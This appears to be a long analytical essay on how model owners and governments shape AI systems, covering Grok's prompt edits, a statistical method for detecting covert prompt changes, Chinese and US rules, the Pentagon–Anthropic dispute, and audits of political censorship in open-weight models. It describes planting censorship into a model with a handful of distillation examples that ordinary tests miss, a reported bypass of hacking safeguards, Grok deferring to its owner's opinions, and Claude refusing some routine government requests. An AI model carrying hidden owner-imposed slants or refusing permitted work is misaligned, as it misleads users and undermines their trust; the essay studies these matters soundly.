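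Sometimes outsiders can't tell which method a company used. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes the climate scientist Andrew Dessler, who found Grok 3 promoting fringe arguments that earlier versions had not. A reporter asked Grok about this, and its answer was that xAI had tried to make it politically neutral. That is weak evidence, since a model's account of its own training is unreliable.

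### Leans that nobody is known to have ordered

Musk's efforts may not have worked very well. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and a third researcher asked Americans to judge how the major models released by late summer 2025 answered contentious political questions. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* reports that people rated Grok the most left-wing. Even Democrats saw a left-wing bias in almost every model. These ratings are compatible with the Times result, because a model can move to the right on many questions and still strike readers as left-wing. But they do mean that an owner's public campaign to change a model is poor evidence of how the model ends up.

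A strong political lean is also poor evidence that an owner imposed one. On 21 October 2026 a research team called Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in 479 American races, three times per race, with web search switched on and an instruction not to hedge. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, worked through the published data:

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
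| Answers collected | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 375 | 313 |
| Answers naming a Democrat or Republican | 1,038 | 1,111 |
| Share of those for the favoured party | 91.7% Republican | 97.4% Democratic |
| Races refused all three times, with search off and candidates named | 441 of 479 | 43 of 479 |

A single round of questions can't show that anyone changed a model's answers. Grok's preference matches its owner's politics, which might lead someone to suspect him, but OpenAI's model leaned even more heavily the other way, and the study contains no sign that anyone at OpenAI arranged it. Both companies' consumer apps refused the same question, and OpenAI objected that API tests do not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Grok's lean also depended on the set-up. It mostly refused once the researchers switched off search and supplied the names, but they made both changes together, so either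 could be the cause.

Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced the sources that five models used for questions about the 2026 Senate races. They found that Grok drew heavily on The New York Times, even though xAI had used its prompts to warn Grok against the mainstream media for much of the previous year.

Documented changes at other companies have been commercial or accidental. OpenAI's sycophantic update was a mistake with no known political aim. Anthropic's withdrawn policy on suspected competitors comes closer to capture, since it served the owner at the expense of some users, who were not meant to notice, but its purpose was to protect a business. Grok may dominate the record because xAI interfered more than its rivals did, because Musk complains in public and xAI's prompts are easy to read, or both.

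### What a downloaded Grok would have preserved

Throughout all four episodes, the only Grok model with open weights was Grok-1, which xAI had released in March 2024 under a permissive licence. It was a raw text predictor, "not fine-tuned for any particular task" in xAI's words. Willison (2024) noted in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* that it needed around 320 gigabytes of graphics memory. Someone with that hardware could have avoided Musk's edits, but would have had to post-train the model to get a usable assistant.

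In August 2025 xAI published Grok 2.5, its best model of 2024. The download is about 500 gigabytes and the model needs eight graphics processors, according to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*. The licence forbids using it to develop or train other large models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. Anyone with a copy has a version of Grok that predates the 2025 episodes and doesn't include the prompts that caused them. Musk promised to release the weights of Grok 3 within about six months. In February 2026 he answered "Yes" when asked whether xAI would open it, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model*, but the weights do not appear to have been released. Grok 4 has also stayed closed.

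If xAI had published the weights of Grok 3 and Grok 4 at launch, a copy of Grok 3 would have avoided the February, May and July prompts, and its answers would probably have resembled those of the business version. A copy of Grok 4 would have kept the tendency to look for Musk's opinion. Anyone running it could have weakened this tendency with an instruction like xAI's, or by not connecting the model to X.

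It was easier for a dissatisfied user to open ChatGPT, or pay for the version of Grok without the prompt, than to run a private copy of a model. Neither a rival chatbot nor a private copy would have changed what other people read on X, where Grok kept replying to the public. In these episodes, an owner changed how one provider's model answered while other providers remained available. Open weights are meant as a hedge for when those alternatives are gone too.

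xAI still controlled the business version, a weakness that a downloaded copy doesn't share. In October 2026, Convovo's researchers sent requests to Grok without adding a system prompt, but 林 reports that every request contained about 1,240 extra tokens of input that they could neither read nor remove. The hidden text may only be instructions for using the search tool. Someone running the weights at home would know what the input contained, because they would have written all of it.

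### Which changes come to light

Each of the four episodes left an obvious trace. Users read the February instruction in the prompt. In May Grok brought up South Africa in unrelated conversations, in July it praised Hitler, and Grok 4 showed its searches on screen. A more careful owner could have told the model to mention a critic's mistakes slightly more often, or to leave one kind of source out of its summaries. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody can estimate from them how often owners interfere.

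Individual users can't easily notice subtle changes by a model's owner, because answers also vary by chance and with the person asking. *AI Pandering* (2026) found that both ChatGPT and Grok adjust what they present according to the politics they infer from a conversation. Two friends who compare answers may therefore find a difference that the owner didn't introduce.

Regular measurement does better. The researchers behind *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024, which gave them a record to check later answers against. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, propose a cheaper method that needs only a handful of questions on a topic:

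1. Ask the model each question several times and keep the answers as a baseline. Later, do the same again.
2. Convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, average each batch, and measure how similar the two averages are.
3. For each question, shuffle the old and new answers together, split them at random, and measure the similarity again. Repeat this many times.
4. If fewer than 5% of the random splits are as dissimilar as the real batches, report a change.

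The method caught 73 of 77 religious slants that the researchers added to GPT-4o's prompt, with one false alarm in 23 unchanged cases. It also caught all 62 prompts that made the same model believe a conspiracy theory, even though the model was told not to mention the belief and was not asked about it. When the researchers added a conservative Christian outlook to Grok 4's real prompt, the method detected the change in all 37 trials and raised no false alarms in 13 unchanged trials.

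Those trials used a single altered version of the Grok prompt. xAI's own altered prompt from May would have been a better test, but Kröger and Barkett could not use it because the company never published it. The method is also oversensitive, since correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt can trigger it. At a 5% threshold, a daily check on one topic would produce about 18 false alarms a year for an unchanged model. Statisticians can correct for repeated testing, but the test would then miss more small changes. An auditor would still have to work out whether a real change was political or routine.

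Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to the prompt, and the method needs a baseline from before the change. If an owner had trained his preferences into the model before its first release, the baseline would already include them, and later comparisons would not reveal them.

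## Case reports of governments pressing providers

An owner can change a model by instructing their own staff, but a government usually has to go through a provider. It can put pressure on values, meaning what the model asserts or refuses, or on access, meaning who may use the model and for what.

### China's rules for generative AI

China makes the broadest demand. In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect that August. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. Services must uphold core socialist values and must not produce content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. The same article bans pornography and ethnic hatred, which many democracies also restrict.

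The law sets conditions on doing business. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator. The provider is legally responsible for what its model produces. If it discovers illegal output, it must stop the output, correct the model (for example, by retraining it), and report the matter. Officials may also ask where the training data came from and how workers labelled it.

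A technical standard of February 2024 set numerical thresholds for these duties. A provider should keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those questions. A second bank contains questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them. Because a model that declined every political question would fail, providers have to make their models give acceptable answers, which encourages soft censorship as well as refusals.

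The rules affect training data, post-training, filters and access. Providers have complied. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, and no major Chinese provider is known to have challenged the rules in court. The measures exempt models that nobody offers to the public in China, so a company could publish less restricted weights abroad. But companies often publish models closely related to those behind their domestic chatbots, and researchers have found political refusals in downloaded copies.

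The 2024 standard also required providers that build on another company's model to choose one registered with the regulator. A start-up in Shanghai therefore couldn't run a public chatbot on an unregistered foreign open-weight model. Someone who could get a copy of the same model and run it privately would fall outside the rules for public services.

### The US order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. It requires language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its chief example of an ideology that distorts answers. The failures it lists include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

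The government's leverage is its purchasing power. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts, and a vendor that breaks them can lose the contract and pay for the removal of its product. The order mainly concerns post-training and system prompts, where a developer could deliberately add a political judgement. It exempts judgements that the user asked for or can readily see, so vendors can partly comply by disclosing what they do.

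The White House budget office's guidance of 11 December 2025 also relies on disclosure. Agencies must obtain a vendor's acceptable-use policy, a document describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report bad answers. They can ask for more, such as information about system prompts, but vendors don't have to hand over their weights.

There is little evidence that the order changed models. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less political bias than earlier ones on its own test. Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness the following month. Both companies had commercial reasons to do this work, and neither presented it as a response to the order. OpenAI's model overwhelmingly favoured Democrats in Convovo's October 2026 test, which would be hard to explain if the order had pushed general-purpose models to the right. However, that test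 doesn't show what federal employees receive, because a vendor can supply agencies with a separate model or prompt.

The order looks more like procurement than capture because it is public, vendors can challenge its application, and it governs what the state buys for itself. Its definition of neutrality is still open to dispute, since the officials who apply it answer to a president with views on what counts as "woke". The main danger to other users, which Ball and Hackemann describe, is that a company will apply one government's rules to everybody.

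### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history as undisputed in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

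Amodei gave the department partly technical reasons. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Anthropic did not object to military work in general. Its policy for the department already permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis.

The two limits were part of Anthropic's usage policy. The department used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the policy there. A monitoring tool recorded risk scores for prompts, but it couldn't block anything, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The company could only object if it learned of a breach.

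#### The argument against a vendor's limits

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, argued that Anthropic had no right to set such limits. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, he told reporters that Congress passes laws, the president signs them and agencies write the regulations, so a company that adds its own policies is making a decision that belongs to elected government. He said the country already had robust surveillance laws, and the department had rules on autonomy for cases such as a drone swarm attacking a base faster than people can react. He did want guardrails, but ones "tuned for military applications".

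In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) warns that military operations face uncertainty when they depend on a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of its software. A commander needs to know in advance what the software will do.

Michael's argument is strongest where a legislature has made the rule. Rosen, in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, notes that the Pentagon's directive on testing autonomous weapons is internal policy, not a statute. The department that wants the weapons can rewrite the directive, so "all lawful uses" partly means whatever the department allows itself. Rosen doesn't think companies should fill the gap. She considers contracts a poor substitute for public rules, and notes that neither Anthropic's terms nor OpenAI's protect foreigners from mass surveillance.

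#### The designation and the two rulings

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree or be designated a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

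*Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (Liang, 2026) reports that Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that same night, accepting the broad clause but negotiating safeguards. According to Rosen, these reportedly include limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Members of the public reacted differently from the government, and Claude overtook ChatGPT in mobile downloads for the first time after the designation.

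The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied it a fair process beforehand. Government lawyers had argued that Anthropic could tamper with deployed models through a back door, then conceded that it had no such access. Lin also thought that officials who feared sabotage by Anthropic would not have proposed declaring it essential to national security. In her view, the Pentagon could choose another vendor but could not impose sweeping penalties on Anthropic.

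Lin cancelled the designation made under one statute, the instruction to contractors, and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal. Its earlier appeal, against Lin's March preliminary order, was still open in October.

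On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the other statute by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. Katsas rejected the retaliation claim because the department had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the contract talks failed. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes this timeline at length.

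Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, she thought Congress had written the statute with hostile states in mind, not a contractor that openly enforces its own terms.

The judges also located the control in different layers. Katsas emphasised post-training, while Lin emphasised the contract. Both accounts may be accurate. Claude is trained to refuse some requests, and in 2025 its commercial version declined some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But Lin's account fits the two disputed limits better, because Anthropic had no way to enforce its policy inside the department's systems. *A Timeline of the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the Washington Post reported in March that the military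 was using Claude in the war against Iran, so the dispute had not stopped the software from working.

As of November the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude was still in force. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. Congress may also intervene. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) described a clause in a defence bill that would forbid designating a domestic company for declining contract terms. But according to the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September, so a court victory would come too late to preserve much of the company's influence there.

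### The June order on foreign users

A Commerce Department directive of 12 June 2026 barred Anthropic from providing its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to any foreign national without approval, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the letter arrived on a Friday afternoon and that the company switched off both models for everyone that night. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

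The department used export controls, which traditionally govern transfers of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* identifies this as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that officials had extended the controls to the mere use of a model, even though a customer who asks it questions never receives the weights.

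The stated concern was cybersecurity. Fable 5 ran on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with safeguards to stop the public from using its hacking abilities. The letter gave no specific details of the danger, but officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, would produce similar results. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

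Both models returned on 1 July, nineteen days later, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Constantin reports that people far from the dispute, including developers in India, lost the service in the meantime.

Observers disagreed about the motive. Dean Ball, who had not yet joined OpenAI, couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, and called it "cartoonish" either way. The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. The safety concern may have been genuine, but a private letter without detailed reasons gave customers no way to judge or contest it. By that test, the procedure was closer to capture than to ordinary regulation.

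Nothing in these reports suggests that officials asked Anthropic to change Claude's political answers. But pressure over access can still affect a model's values, because a company that can lose all its foreign customers in one evening has a reason to avoid annoying the officials who send such letters. Outsiders might not notice if its next model were slightly more deferential.

### How open weights remove a provider's veto

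Anthropic could resist the Pentagon because it still controlled what the Pentagon wanted. A developer that has published its weights can refuse to help, but it can't withhold the model. The state's engineers can fine-tune away refusals that get in their way. A licence may forbid military use, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover the breach and then find a court with power over a foreign army.

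Such a licence had already failed to stop Chinese military researchers. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the army's leading research body. They had fine-tuned an early version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The resulting model, ChatBIT, was meant to process intelligence and support operational decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, and the company said the researchers had no authorisation, but it had no practical way to take the model back.

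That report shows that the researchers adapted the model, but not that the army used it in operations. A Meta executive doubted that such a small dataset could add much. China probably benefits even less from Llama today, because Chinese companies publish strong models of their own. Days after the report, Meta changed its policy to allow US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, but this did not remove the Chinese researchers' access to the model.

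On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, according to Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. The department said it would use their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". Most of the companies supply closed models or cloud services, but the chipmaker Nvidia also publishes the Nemotron family of open models, and the start-up Reflection AI develops open models.

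This phrase applies to all seven companies, so the announcement doesn't indicate that the Pentagon got broader permission from the open-model developers than from the closed ones. It also doesn't show whether the contracts contain specific limits. OpenAI's February agreement reportedly combined a broad clause with narrower safeguards, required the model to run only in the cloud, and placed company engineers inside the Pentagon. An open-model developer could negotiate similar promises. But if the Pentagon broke them, a closed provider might notice and could stop supplying updates, while an open-model developer's published model would remain available to download.

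The agreements are modest evidence that open weights free a state from providers' refusals, because the Pentagon could already find willing closed providers. Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and he was mostly right. The department needed several months of work to replace Claude after Anthropic's refusal, but the military still had access to AI. Open weights would matter more to the Pentagon if every leading closed provider refused the same use, because they would limit the effect of a joint refusal.

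A state with enough power over its providers can also use the law to get some of the independence that open weights would give it, including freedom from the providers' veto. Constantin reports that since a presidential memo in June, vendors have needed official permission before they switch off, weaken or alter a model in military use. That gives the Pentagon a stable copy, much as a download would, but gives the public nothing.

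### Whom open weights would have helped

| Case | Pressure on | Help to users | Help to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 rules | Values and access | Substantial for people who can get a sound foreign model | Little for censorship; some for military research |
| US "woke AI" order | Values | Little so far | Some, since agencies could tune their own model |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Access to prohibited uses | Little | Substantial |
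| June directive | Access | Substantial, for those with enough computing power | Would have defeated the order and armed other states |

For people in China, the most useful open-weight models are those that Chinese regulators never shaped. A student with a question about Taiwan could run one privately and avoid the filters, the registered account and the state-approved answer. A Chinese model might give the approved answer even when run privately. The state doesn't need open weights to censor domestic providers, which already comply, though its army did gain a free starting point from Llama.

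If models became more partisan under the "woke AI" order, an open model released before July 2025 would still be available as an alternative. So far there is little sign that users need one for that reason. Agencies could benefit sooner, by fine-tuning an open model to the administration's idea of neutrality without changing commercial models, which might even protect other users. A less scrupulous administration could also fine-tune an open model to give civil servants propaganda.

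In the Pentagon's case, open weights would mainly have helped the state. If Anthropic had published Claude's weights, the department could have used the model for surveillance or autonomous weapons without the company's permission. Whether that is a gain depends on who should set the limits. People who accept Michael's argument would welcome the end of a company's veto, but Americans who fear mass surveillance would have lost one of the few obstacles to it, however weak. Contractors would have gained little from having their own copy, because a ban on a supplier's products in defence work can cover software that contractors run themselves.

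The June directive is the best American case for the hedge. If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights before 12 June, foreign hospitals and software companies with suitable machines could have kept using the model through all nineteen days of the ban, and a longer ban would have made their copies more valuable. But publishing the weights would also have given criminals and foreign intelligence services access to the hacking abilities that the safeguards were meant to contain. Most customers could handle a short interruption more safely by switching to Opus 4.8 or another company's model.

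## Audits of political restrictions inside open-weight models

A downloaded copy of Fable 5 would still have carried whatever values Anthropic had trained into it. This matters more for Chinese models, because their developers train them under the state's content rules. The hedge's third premise is that a copy has sound values or that its holders can repair them. Several research teams have tested whether models have sound values by asking them large numbers of questions.

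### How an audit works

An auditor asks several models a fixed list of questions, sorts the answers into categories and compares the rates. A high refusal rate may only mean that a model is cautious about everything, so the better designs use matched prompts, which differ in a single detail. If a model helps with a petition in Toronto but declines the same petition in Chengdu, general caution can't explain the difference. Auditors also repeat questions in several languages, because a model's answer tends to draw on text in the language of the question.

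Hard censorship is fairly easy to count, but to detect soft censorship, an auditor needs some idea of what a complete answer contains. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, check whether answers include key facts. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, has to mention that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, compare each model's answers with those of other models. They count an omission if a model doesn't mention that a politician is accused of a certain crime but at least 80% of the others do.

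The source of a restriction is the hardest thing to establish, because most audits send questions through a company's own service, where a refusal might come from the model's weights or from a filter around them.

### The same petition in two countries

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models 216 political requests in English, each from "an ordinary citizen" and about something lawful and peaceful. The requests covered 18 topics, such as pension reform and voter identification, and varied by place (Chinese, foreign or invented cities), task (organising other people or writing something alone) and attitude (for or against the government's policy). Only the names of the cities and the government differed between places.

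Two AI reviewers labelled the responses. They counted a response as a refusal if it gave no help, even if it politely sent the user to official channels, but not if it hedged and still gave some help. Human coders checked 480 responses and agreed closely with the AI labels.

| Share of requests refused | About China | About a foreign country | About an invented place | To organise others | To write alone |
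|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max, Kimi K2.6 | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

Setting a request in China instead of abroad raised the Chinese models' refusal rate by 62 percentage points. Tests with invented cities show that the models were not simply reacting to a place name. Kimi offered a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when the petition was in Chinese cities, it did not help and instead explained that citizens may express opinions in accordance with the law.

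The tasks are based on research on Chinese social media. Censors there tolerate much criticism, from which the leadership learns what is going wrong, and concentrate on posts that could lead people to act together. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Chinese models. A request to organise people raised refusals by 27 percentage points, while opposition to the government raised them by 15. The models refused 53.7% of requests to organise people in support of the government, compared with 23.6% of requests to write in its favour. Organising a non-political event, such as a charity book drive, raised refusals by only 8 points, but with just four Chinese models, a strict test could not rule out chance as the reason for this difference.

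The models also distinguished less between criticism and organising than the human censors did. They refused 42% of requests that criticised a government and asked for no help with organising. When the researchers separately asked the models to label each request, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi correctly labelled criticism as involving no organising 95% of the time, yet they had refused about a fifth of all the requests they labelled this way. Doubao often declined to label requests, including in 61 of 72 attempts when the request was about organising people in China.

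In Chinese, the effect of organising was about the same, but the gap between China and other countries shrank to less than 20 points, partly because the models refused less openly. More than a fifth of their political answers in Chinese gave only hedged or partial help, compared with about 2% in English. Counting these answers as failures to help widens the gap to 32 points. An auditor who counted only refusals would have missed much of the restriction that Chinese speakers face.

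### Law or the developer's choice

These results don't establish that Chinese law caused the refusals, because Chinese and American companies also differ in their training data, methods and customers. Liu and colleagues suggest three possible causes but can't separate them. A developer may restrict too much because the penalty for restricting too little is worse, safety training on other subjects may have affected political answers, or the training text may already have contained the slant.

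The American results also make a purely legal explanation harder to accept. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google refused 22.9% of the requests about China and almost none of the others, even though these companies don't train their models to satisfy the Chinese regulator. The models may have learned to avoid helping people do things that could get them arrested. The same caution could explain part of the Chinese models' gap, but hardly all of it, because that gap is nearly three times as large.

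Comparing national averages gives a less certain result. In a separate test with 58 pairs of harmful requests, one political and one not, the gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But about a quarter of the 70 ways to divide the eight models into two groups of four gave a difference at least as large. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

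Pan and Xu offer better evidence about the law, although the models they tested date from 2023 and early 2025. They compiled 145 questions from events that China had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models had a refusal rate above 3%.

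Pan and Xu then tested other explanations. The language of the question mattered much less than the model's origin, which is evidence against censored Chinese training text as the main cause. The gap between Chinese and other models also narrowed considerably on 30 less sensitive questions, which would be unexpected if Chinese companies simply built weaker or more cautious models. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model in the study that predated the 2023 rules. This fits the legal explanation, though ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness equally well. Pan and Xu conclude that regulation may be an important factor but don't claim to have proved it.

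They also found wrong answers where one might have expected a refusal. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. A student who asked because she didn't know who Liu was might believe it.

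### Refusals and omissions in six languages

Noels and colleagues covered more countries with a simpler question. They analysed what 14 models from the West, China and Russia wrote when asked to "tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. Only 3.3% of the roughly 156,000 responses were refusals. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people from Russia. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often about people from China.

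Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused questions about Chinese figures, but it left out many points that other models mentioned. An audit of refusals alone would have rated it one of the more open Chinese models. The measure of omissions is rough, because models that write short answers omit more and the panel of models that sets the standard is mostly Western. For people from China, the panel's answers agreed on an accusation or a credit concerning crime in only 9 of 57 cases.

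The wording of a refusal gives some clue to its source. Noels and colleagues attribute error messages and identical stock replies to filters, and refusals with varying wording to the model's training. By this test, GigaChat and YandexGPT relied partly on filters, while Qwen's refusals came from the model itself. The test can go wrong because a model can also learn a stock reply in training, as DeepSeek R1 did.

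### The restrictions inside DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Users soon found that it avoided Chinese political subjects in the company's app. *R1dacted* reports that the model also avoided them when people ran it on their own machines, where the company has no filter.

Researchers collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, removed any that OpenAI or Meta models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that DeepSeek's R1 censored. In 97% of these cases, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and recited a positive statement about China. It refused outright in less than 3%. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it answered that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification would surely come. The full R1 is far too large for a laptop, but a student might use it through an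 independent host and get a fluent answer in Beijing's words, with no sign that anything was missing.

Since the researchers chose the questions because R1 censored them, the collection can't show how often ordinary users encounter censorship. For a fairer measure, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored more than 90% of the questions on 86 of the topics, and two-thirds of those on the Great Leap Forward, the campaign that led to mass famine around 1960. Translation reduced censorship only somewhat. R1 censored nearly all of the original 10,030 questions in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi.

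DeepSeek also released six smaller models distilled from R1, some of which fit on a laptop. The researchers ran all six on their own processors, and the same questions triggered censorship in only 0.15% to 0.30% of cases. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites this study as evidence that the censorship transfers to distilled models, which overstates the study's findings. But the researchers looked for refusals and stock statements, so the low figures may leave out slanted answers that the distilled models reasoned their way to.

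The team then deliberately tried to transfer the censorship. They added 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 typical distillation examples and trained a small Qwen model on the mixture. The new model censored 191 of 200 further questions about Taiwan, while its mathematics and science scores barely fell. With only ten censored examples, the rate was 82%, or 98.5% if all ten used the same refusal sentence. The censorship also spread to Chinese political topics that the examples had not covered.

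Distillation therefore seems to pass on a restriction mainly when the examples touch on the restricted subject. A company that distils a Chinese model to improve its own model's mathematics may get little of the censorship. But a developer can deliberately add a restriction with a handful of examples, and ordinary performance tests would not reveal it.

### Slant from developers and from state media

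In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of ideology subtler than refusals and stock phrases. In late 2024 they asked 19 models to describe 3,991 public figures, without mentioning politics. They then showed each one to the same model in a new conversation and asked how favourably the description portrayed the person.

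Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minorities relatively favourably. Chinese models answering in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably than American models answering in English did, while the American models gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Models from companies in the same country also differed. Baidu's was closer to official Chinese positions than Alibaba's, perhaps because Alibaba wants customers abroad.

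Five of the 19 models ran on the researchers' own machines, so no company's filter could have affected them, and some of these five showed the most distinctive political leanings in the study. The Arabic-oriented models Jais and Silma were at the conservative and nationalist end of the range. The German-led Teuken, which its developers designed to reflect European values, was an outlier near the opposite end when it answered in French or Spanish. These models are small, and the study did not try to identify causes, but the leanings must have come from the weights.

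A developer may not know about a slant that a model picks up from its training text. Waight and colleagues searched an open training corpus for Chinese state media and found that the matches were concentrated in politics, reaching 24% of the Chinese-language documents that mention certain leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would miss most of the copies.

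To separate the effect of state media from that of Chinese writing in general, they also trained copies of Llama 2 on government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same subjects, or ordinary Chinese web pages. All three made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, and scripted news had the largest effect. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on web pages answered yes, but the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy. The effect persisted even though the researchers had given every copy the same ordinary English post-training after this training and before testing.

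Commercial models show a matching pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75% of cases. On questions about other subjects, they were split evenly. Across 37 countries whose languages are spoken mostly within their borders, GPT and Claude models described governments in places with less press freedom more favourably in the local language than in English. This is only a correlation, and nobody outside the companies knows what those models were trained on, but together with the Llama experiment it suggests that a state can influence models whose developers it doesn't control.

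### American and European models by the same standard

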